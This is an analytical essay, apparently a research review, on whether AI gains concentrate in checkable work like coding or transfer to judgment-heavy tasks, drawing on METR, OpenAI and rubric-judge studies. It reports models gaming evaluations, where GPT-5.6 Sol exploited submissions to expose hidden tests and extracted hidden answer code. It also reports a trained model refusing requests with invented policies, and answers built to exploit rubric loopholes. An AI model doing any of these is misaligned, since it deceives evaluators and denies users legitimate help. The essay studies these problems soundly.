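In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks with reinforcement learning alone improved its scores by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks, but all six test coding.

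In the most informative of these experiments, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five copies of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model, each on one kind of professional task. One copy learned to answer questions about PDF documents, with an AI judge checking its answers against expected values. Its score rose from 13.5% to 21.5% on AutomationBench, a set of office jobs that require business software it had never used in training. This 8-point gain was about 63% of the 12.7 points gained by a copy trained on similar software.

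The habit of looking things up carried over. On tasks that came with a spreadsheet, the share in which the model never opened the spreadsheets or file store fell from 27.5% to 11.7%. Training did not consistently reduce rule-breaking, however. The document-trained copy broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7%. The copy trained on business software, which lost its reward when it changed something it should have left alone, broke rules less often than before.

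Transfer could also fail between tasks that look almost the same. The copy trained on coding gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but lost 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, although both consist of real software problems. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.3 points in the agent software it had trained with and 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, in different agent software. The copy trained on charts gained 11.2 points on a chart-reading test when it could measure the chart with code, and 0.2 when it couldn't. It had learned to measure rather than to see better. A habit seems to transfer when the new task gives the model a chance to use it, which similar subject matter doesn't guarantee.

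### How much transfer each view needs

Capability gains can still concentrate in easily verified domains even with a good deal of transfer, as long as t, the share of the extra gain that carries over, stays below 1 and nothing else closes the gap. The stronger claim that models will stay *poor* at judgment requires t to be near zero and progress from pre-training to be slow.

People who expect gains to spread need t to be close to 1 if they are relying on transfer alone to keep the gap from growing. If they expect only that judgment will improve quickly, a much lower t is enough. The view that data and lab attention matter most doesn't depend on any particular t. It predicts that transfer will vary with what the model has already seen, and the differences between Qwen and Gemma, and between mathematics and logic puzzles, roughly fit this prediction.

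The results for conversation give a very rough idea of t. The earlier illustration of the concentration argument assumed that reinforcement learning adds 8 points a year to checkable work. If 45% of that carries over, as for Qwen3-4B-Base on AlpacaEval 2, judgment-heavy work gains 3.6 points a year from transfer and the gap grows by 4.4. If 17% carries over, as for Llama, judgment-heavy work gains 1.4 and the gap grows by 6.6. Both calculations generously treat a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge as a stand-in for judgment.

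Transfer between checkable tasks is often substantial, but uneven and sometimes negative. Transfer to conversation is partial, and may be small once a model can already converse. For expert judgment, t is unknown, because none of these experiments trained a model only on checkable tasks and then had experts assess its judgment on something like the memo.

Yin and colleagues found that, in every model they tried, training directly on open-ended prompts with a learned reward improved conversation far more than training with any verifier did. If the same is true of expert work, progress there will depend more on whether developers can build a judge good enough to train against than on transfer from mathematics.

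## What measurements of current models show

The transfer experiments changed one thing at a time in fairly small models. Leading labs train much larger models on every kind of reward they can get to work. Tests of those larger models can show which kinds of work have improved, but they can't separate the causes of an improvement.

Models may be worse at judgment-heavy work than at checkable work today, which is a gap in *level*, or they may be improving at it more slowly, which is a gap in *rate*. Suppose a model can do coding tasks that take a person 16 hours but only judgment tasks that take half an hour, a ratio of 32, or five doublings. If both task lengths double every four months, judgment stays 20 months behind coding. If the length of judgment tasks doubles only every eight months while coding keeps its pace, the ratio grows to 64 after eight months and 128 after sixteen. A growing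 ratio would be evidence that gains are concentrating in checkable work, while a constant one is consistent with gains spreading.

### Time horizons on checkable software

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of both how capable AI models are and how fast they are improving. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

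An agent with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

These tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can evaluate the result, so the horizon measures checkable work almost by design. Progress on that work has been fast. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original series. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America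 reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

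Results from automated tests also need interpretation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

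### Two forecasts of the horizon

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on easily verified programming, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. If those arguments had been right, the leading model's time horizon might already have reached 8 hours, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that. Labs had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

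At the 2025 pace, the leading time horizon would have reached about 6 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart that month, reached about 12 hours. The fast scenario for checkable programming missed its original date, but the leading horizon passed 8 hours within six months of that date.

On 14 January 2026, when the leading horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the leading horizon in two and a half months (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

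The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older task set has few long tasks, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The task set therefore can't show whether models passed Cotra's median, let alone the 80th percentile.

Cotra's cautious forecast for easily checked work was too low, which supports people who expect fast gains there. But the result doesn't show whether gains will concentrate in such work, because someone who expects gains everywhere would also have predicted a higher number. Testing that would require an equally precise forecast for work that requires judgment, and a measure with a long enough record to score it.

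### Judgment tasks

One task in METR's November update resembles the memo. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. An evaluation designer decides what is worth measuring, much as the research director decides what is worth funding, and no program can check whether either decision is good.

Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article doesn't define the bar. The two statements conflict if a design had to be useful to clear it, but both can be true if a competent design could clear it without being worth METR's time to build. In that case, the models are still weak at designing evaluations but have clearly improved over a year.

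In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release using a collection of arguments that already had ratings. Testing each new model against existing ratings takes little work, but a model may score badly either because it reasons poorly or because it reasons well but weighs the arguments differently from the raters.

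*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) evaluates models' judgment in designing studies separately from their judgment in choosing questions. Its test, SnyderBench, compares models' ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The memo needs both skills, so a model that can explain how each of the three projects should run may still recommend the least interesting one.

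Hall and Myers also cite a much more optimistic analysis, which found that AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If so, at least one kind of judgment is improving as fast as coding. This judgment may be narrower, since deciding which experiment to run next is easier when someone has already chosen the question. A narrower skill would also fit the results of Anthropic's next-step test, in which models did better than researchers mainly when the researcher had taken a detour.

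Epoch AI has used InnovationEval to try to measure whether AI can automate the whole job of AI research and development. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No" based on early evidence. This finding is about current ability, and a model could be improving quickly and still get the same answer.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff hand real research tasks to coding agents every day, and the company has begun to publish how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, covers the period up to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

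| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved quickly on tasks that nobody designed as a benchmark. They did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

The rates also differed greatly by category, as EconoTimes reports. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as good at watching tests and shaky at writing core code. If checkability determined where models do well, serving code should rank high, because a program can compare the new code's output with the old code's and time both. Monitoring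 a training run involves more interpretation, since someone has to decide whether an odd curve is a fault or harmless noise.

Other differences between the categories could explain this. Serving code can be intricate, and an agent may need many processors to test whether its version works under load. The code would then be checkable in principle but hard for the agent to check as it works. Redwood Research thought that an agent's ability to check its own work mattered more than whether developers could score the task in training. Monitoring may mostly require patience. Two categories aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but they are evidence against using checkability alone to predict which research tasks agents can do.

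OpenAI's way of measuring success also leaves out much of the work that depends on judgment. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the company's earlier method. An AI agent looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. A bug fix usually leaves such evidence within hours, but advice about which project to pursue may leave none for months. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

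In the September report, over half of agents' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks from January to July involved at least one human intervention. When someone has to redirect an agent halfway through a task, the agent has done much of the work, but the person may have supplied the judgment.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also make the rise from 23% to 46% overstate or understate how much the agents improved. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, raising monitoring from 10% to 30% of all tasks lifts overall success from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, which would lower the overall success rate.

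### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate AI. He estimated METR horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. For the same models, the estimated horizon at 80% success was 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

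Naam faults benchmark builders for preferring clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, because real work is messier, even in computer science. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

METR accepts much of this. METR (2026) pointed out in January that every task in its set is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. None of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person, so a horizon of three years wouldn't show whether an AI could replace someone on a three-year project. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A ratio of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. On software that is especially easy to check, Redwood Research estimated a horizon about 20 times longer than METR's.

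Some of the ratio comes from how people measure task length. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, so they take longer than someone who knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced team member, they are shorter for the same task. The 26.7-hour figure is also an estimate from other benchmarks, in a range where METR considers its own task set unreliable.

In the most important reply, Naam's critics suggested that the 80% threshold is harder to reach because some of the tasks employees assign are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea could never work. If a share q of tasks is impossible, an agent must succeed at 0.8/(1 − q) of the others to reach 80% overall. That is 89% when q is 10%. When q is 20%, it is 100%, so even a nearly perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

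OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check on whether the threshold matters. METR's type of curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(h),

where p is the chance of success and h is the task's length in hours. Treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, gives one curve for March and another for October:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
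|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the data's 2-to-8-hour range, but 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is almost as fast as METR's benchmark series.

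Naam can be right that the 80% horizon barely moved even though agents improved quickly on the tasks they usually fail. In the calculation, both happen because b fell from 0.69 to 0.46, meaning that success came to depend less on a task's length. Impossible tasks or missing context would have this effect, since either can make an agent fail short tasks as well as long ones. The slow growth at 80% would still discourage someone who needs reliable help.

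Naam compares benchmarks with real work, which is different from comparing checkable work with judgment-heavy work. Much of what OpenAI's researchers delegate is code they can test, so his ratios show that messy conditions lower performance a lot even when someone can check the result.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Judging the same work by two standards avoids many of these problems. METR (2026) repeated its earlier comparison of tests and human review on a larger scale. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The five models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change. METR counted any change that failed the tests as a rejection.

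Maintainers often disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

METR also compared how fast the two scores were rising. The table shows the test score minus the maintainers' score, with standard errors in brackets:

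| Data | Gap in level (points) | Gap in rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only the project scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only the project Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| All, without the 0.68 adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

The gap in level appears in every row. The gap in rate of improvement is weak evidence at best, because it nearly disappears among the leading models and reverses for scikit-learn, where the maintainers' score rose faster than the test score.

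Some of the gap in level has nothing to do with judgment. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and a better test suite could have caught many of those. Other changes worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, which is closer to a failure of taste. Most of the progress METR saw between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in this second area, code quality.

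GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. This gap is hard to explain by how easily the work can be checked, since every model faced the same tests and maintainers. It fits Karpathy's view that results depend on what each lab focuses on, although METR didn't investigate the cause.

METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of a limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

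### Uneven progress within checkable work

Epoch AI's study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated found a speedup in three measures, which draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify, but the study didn't measure such work, so it can't show whether gains are concentrated in easily verified domains. The study compared eight curve shapes by how well each predicted later results. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training did best, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the size of the speedup is uncertain.

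METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared rates of progress within checkable work. It found that by August, the rates of mathematical discovery and of finding software vulnerabilities had clearly changed. METR also assembled histories of record-setting improvements on seven optimisation problems, including compressing text, training a small language model quickly and making the chess program Stockfish stronger. None of the seven sped up comparably, although language models had contributed to the records for two of them.

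Optimisation has most of the properties that Wei lists. A computer can time a program or measure a compressed file, and it can rank thousands of attempts without human judgment. Yet the records have not started falling faster, as they should have if those properties were enough. People may have already found most of the available improvements, or labs may be keeping their best results private. A model can speed up an ordinary training program many times over, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests, without beating a record that experts have worked on for years.

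The most striking gains have been in mathematics. In 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and proved that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation. Meanwhile, the top models still occasionally failed simple visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, even though the answers are easier to check than any of these proofs.

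### Few judges and few tasks

Measurements of judgment are much less precise than the time horizon. METR can easily score a thousand attempts with a program, but a researcher has to read each evaluation design a model proposes and judge whether it would work. If 10% of a model's designs are useful, METR's staff would have a 12% chance of finding no useful ones in a sample of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share that are useful, they would need to read about 140 designs from each year's models.

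Small panels also make it hard to set a reliable standard. METR's adjustment factor of 0.68 comes from only 47 human changes, so random variation alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.81. A model with a raw approval rate of 34% could then have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers' standards may also change as they see more AI-written code. If reviewers become stricter, models could improve without their approval rates rising.

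Matt Putz, a researcher on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

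Larger panels would reduce the noise, but comparing rates also requires a common unit, and even the time horizon isn't a steady one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

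The judgment tasks lack even that scale. If models' software horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. In about the same time, the evaluations models designed went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", and there is no agreed way to tell which improvement was larger.

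## Whether AI judges can teach judgment-heavy work

If AI judges can supply a good enough reward, developers can train models directly on judgment-heavy work and don't have to rely on transfer from mathematics. Most recent attempts use rubrics, because scoring a response against a list of specific criteria depends less on the judge's taste than giving it a single overall score does.

### One training run, step by step

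Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions. One is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit (a measure of the imbalance) of 40. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast can cause harm.

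GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the reference answer and wrote seven criteria. Five of them, slightly reworded, illustrate the scoring. The weights are the team's for essential, important and optional criteria, plus 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". The four answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
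| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Says that the base deficit shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't recommend the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Reward (marks ÷ 3.9)** | | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.42 | +0.21 | −0.27 | −1.36 |

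The judge marks each criterion yes or no. In *SIGMA* (2026), the judge gets one criterion per call and is told to ignore everything else about the answer, so that doing well on one criterion can't influence the others. Goel and colleagues used a stricter grader, which had to list any general faults, such as vagueness or needless cost, in the part of a research plan that addressed a criterion. It counted the criterion as met only if it found none. Without this rule, the trained model met 19.8% of the criteria instead of 29.7%.

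Training then makes answer A much more likely and D much less likely. Answer C recommends about five times the reference dose but still gets more than half the marks because it includes the calculation and a warning. The judge never checks whether 150 mEq is the best dose, so if the reference answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

Now suppose the model learns to name both doses. It recommends 780 mEq, adds that a cautious doctor might start with 150 to avoid overcorrecting, and mentions the severe acidosis. A lenient judge could give this answer full marks. Someone has to notice the loophole and revise the rubric. *AMARIS* (2026) gives this job to a language model, which reads attempts during training and decides whether the rubric needs a "patch" to close a loophole or an "upgrade" to raise the standard.

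Developers might patch this by requiring the answer to recommend a single dose of about 150 mEq. The evasive answer's score would then drop from 1.0 to 0.74, which is still higher than the score of answer B, which gives the right dose without the calculation. The developers would also have to give the dose more weight or add a separate penalty for dangerous advice, as *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) did when training a model to conduct medical consultations. A patch can also fit one case too closely. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against this by having a panel mark answers to other cases before the panel sees the proposed revision.

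Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with training on a judge's plain 1–10 rating. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The same small OpenAI model judged answers in both training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this model rates highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have that problem, the relative gain was 7%.

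The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of adding up marks. In a separate test, removing the importance labels did no harm (38.8% against 37.2%), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The rubric's coverage seems to matter more than its exact weights.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis of the answer before scoring it. This uses more computing power, but the judge can first work through a dose calculation or look for a missing step.

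Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether having a judge reason helps in training as well as on judging benchmarks. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open OpenAI model, as the standard of quality. They taught smaller models to reproduce its scores, then used those models as judges to train others. The trained models eventually received close to the maximum reward from every kind of judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising when the judge reasoned, but rose and then fell when it didn't.

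A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had rubrics but didn't reason agreed with the standard about as well as an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only models trained with the reasoning judge were rated highly by the standard. Training pushes a model toward answers that its judge overrates, and a fixed test set may contain few of them.

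A judge that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer also gave better results than one that wrote 200, and one that wrote 43 did worst. But the standard of quality was itself a larger AI model, and when the researchers read the highest-scoring model's answers, they found it had learned to refuse requests and justify the refusals with invented policies. Reasoning made the judges better at predicting what the larger model would like, but not necessarily better at judging quality.

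### Models that grade their own drafts

A lab with the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a judge, so it may use the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K2 in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 wrote several responses to each open-ended request and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It judged them by general criteria such as clarity, by criteria that staff wrote for particular kinds of request, and by rules against known tricks such as opening with praise for the user.

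Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that this would make it better at judging essays and advice. This again relies on transfer, but of skill at judging work rather than doing it. K2 ranked fifth overall in a public vote of more than 3,000 blind comparisons, but self-grading was only one part of a long training process, so its contribution can't be determined from the ranking. Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favour confident answers, partly because they penalise hedging.

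According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model can learn from its own judgments if the draft it picks as the best of N is better, on average, than a single draft. The model then recognises better work than it usually produces, and training can push its usual work towards its picks. The researchers tested this on short stories, with GPT-5.2 deciding which story was better. The models' picks beat single drafts even when N was 2. The advantage grew with N, and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for one half its size.

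They then trained the smaller model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy compared eight drafts in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each draft's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, improved the stories overall for about 100 steps and then made them worse, even as the score on that criterion kept rising. So the team added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave half the weight to the newest. The stories kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed rubric stalled within a few hundred.

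This method takes a lot of computation. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons for a single prompt. But it raised the small model's share of wins against a much larger, untrained 14-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to 27.9%.

### What human experts thought

In the most useful studies, people compared the trained model's work with the same model's work before training. In one of these, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues trained a Google model to conduct a first interview with a psychiatric patient.

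| Study | Work | Human judges | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans | 25 machine-learning researchers, 100 goals | 70.0% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Medical consultations | Board-certified clinicians, 97 cases | 87.6% |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Psychiatric interviews | 15 psychiatrists, 60 pairs | 76.7% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Short stories | 3 professional annotators, 500 comparisons each | 70.5% |

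AI judges can clearly teach models something that people value, and in three of these studies those people were experts in the field. It is less clear whether the models learned judgment, because people can prefer an answer for its thoroughness as much as for the judgment it shows.

The psychiatric study suggests that thoroughness was a large part of the improvement. The model took a median of 60 turns per interview after training, up from 8. Its score rose most for taking a history, by 1.21 points on a five-point scale. Taking a history includes asking about past illnesses, which an AI judge can easily check. The model's score for building a relationship with the patient rose by only 0.20, which could be chance.

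Better questions led to better conclusions. The psychiatrists considered the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, up from 33.3%. But the model recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7%. In both medical studies, the developers had written each simulated patient's case in advance, so the judge had something close to an answer key, which a judge of ordinary advice lacks.

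Research plans are closer to the memo, because nobody ran the experiments. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, and the plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to produce good results. But the researchers set the goals, so the study only tested how well a model plans a project someone else has chosen.

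The evidence from law depends more on AI scoring. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), rubric training raised a small model's score for legal reasoning from 4.02 to 4.77, about level with a model nearly seven times its size. The rubric-trained model also predicted courts' final orders, which can be checked without an AI judge, more accurately than a copy rewarded only for predicting them. Apparently, training on an AI judge's scores for intermediate reasoning can improve a model's final answers more than training only on whether those answers are correct.

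### Distinctions a judge can't make

An AI judge can teach only the distinctions it can make. If it gives two memos the same score, training won't favour either, however much better one of them is. If it ranks the worse one higher, training makes the model's memos worse.

In the research-planning experiment, the model's own grader recorded steady improvement in how economical the plans were as training went on, but Claude Sonnet 4, which took no part in training, recorded a decline. The human experts agreed with Claude, preferring the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36.4% of the time. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

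The argument therefore depends on whether recognising good judgment is easier than exercising it. The short stories suggest that it can be, but fiction is easier to judge than most work because a reader's enjoyment is a large part of what makes a story good. A research director may enjoy reading a memo even though it recommends the wrong project. Comparing several memos may help, since one may contain an objection that is missing from the others. But deciding which recommendation is right requires much the same knowledge of the field as making one.

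### How well judges agree with experts

An AI judge can agree with experts overall but not on the most important criterion. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between an AI judge's overall scores for patent drafts and a patent attorney's, but only 0.10 on the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. Agreement was highest on the quality of the figures, so training on the overall score might mostly improve the figures. Agreement was also uneven in *AppellateGen* (2026), where four legal experts checked an AI judge of appeal rulings. Correlations ranged from 0.45 on the facts to 0.77 on the verdict.

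Judges may also notice a flaw and give it too little weight. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that judges of long research reports rewarded recent citations and precise-looking numbers over the rubric's most heavily weighted points. One judge flagged that a report's citations might be fictional but still gave the report credit for being specific.

Experts also disagree with each other, so it is hard to say what would make an AI judge accurate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it a 1 did so because it omitted the decisive legal provision. At least two of the AI judges noted the omission but considered the reasoning acceptable. Scores near the middle agree fairly well with experts' scores on average, but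 a model trained on them wouldn't learn the strict examiner's standard.

Where experts often disagree, an AI judge may do better than a typical expert. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. If one report in each pair is really better and everyone's mistakes are independent, each expert would be right 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58) and the judge 95% of the time.

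That figure is much too precise for a study of ten pairs. At the bottom of the study's confidence interval, the judge would be right only 60% of the time. The calculation also defines the better report as the one experts tend to prefer, so a judge that shares their prejudices would look accurate.

### Whether rubrics and tools can make up for a weak judge

Defenders of AI judges reply that the judge doesn't need expertise if the rubric supplies it. To mark the bicarbonate answer, a judge only has to find the recommended dose and compare it with 150 mEq. Software can also do some of the marking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge copies the relevant value from an answer and passes it to a scoring tool instead of deciding whether the value is correct.

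Experiments support this reply. Goel and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model using a grader of the same size, and the share of criteria it met, as judged by Claude, rose from 12.0% to 21.7%. Using a much larger grader and training for twice as long raised the share only to 23.3%. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate and helped the smallest most. Their test was fairly easy, though, because the judges compared answers that medical practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions.

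But a rubric needs a source of expertise, such as a doctor or a reference answer. When Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write criteria without a reference answer, the model trained on those criteria scored 32.0% on HealthBench. It scored 35.9% when the criteria were written with a reference answer, slightly more than the 34.8% it reached with criteria written by doctors. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) points out that a model writing criteria for its own work may choose trivial ones that it can easily meet.

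A limited amount of expert work may be enough to cover many questions. In *ClinAlign* (2026), criteria that doctors had revised gave better results than a language model's drafts. *ClinAlign* then distilled the doctors' revisions into general principles, and criteria built from those principles worked about as well as the doctors' own. Principles about assessing risk or admitting uncertainty could apply to many questions that no doctor has seen.

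Principles like these could also improve the memo. A model trained on criteria from experienced research directors would probably write memos that experts preferred. But the criteria couldn't specify which project to recommend, because nobody knows which will succeed. Methods such as RLPR, which use no judge and reward the model for assigning a high probability to a reference answer, have the same problem, because nobody knows which recommendation should be the reference answer. To teach a model which project to choose, developers would need records of how past projects turned out.

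## Whether competition will push labs toward gameable judges

Records of how past projects turned out take years to collect, but an AI judge can score a thousand memos in an afternoon. A lab that waits for the records may lose customers to a rival that trains on the judge's scores, even if the judge is easy to fool.

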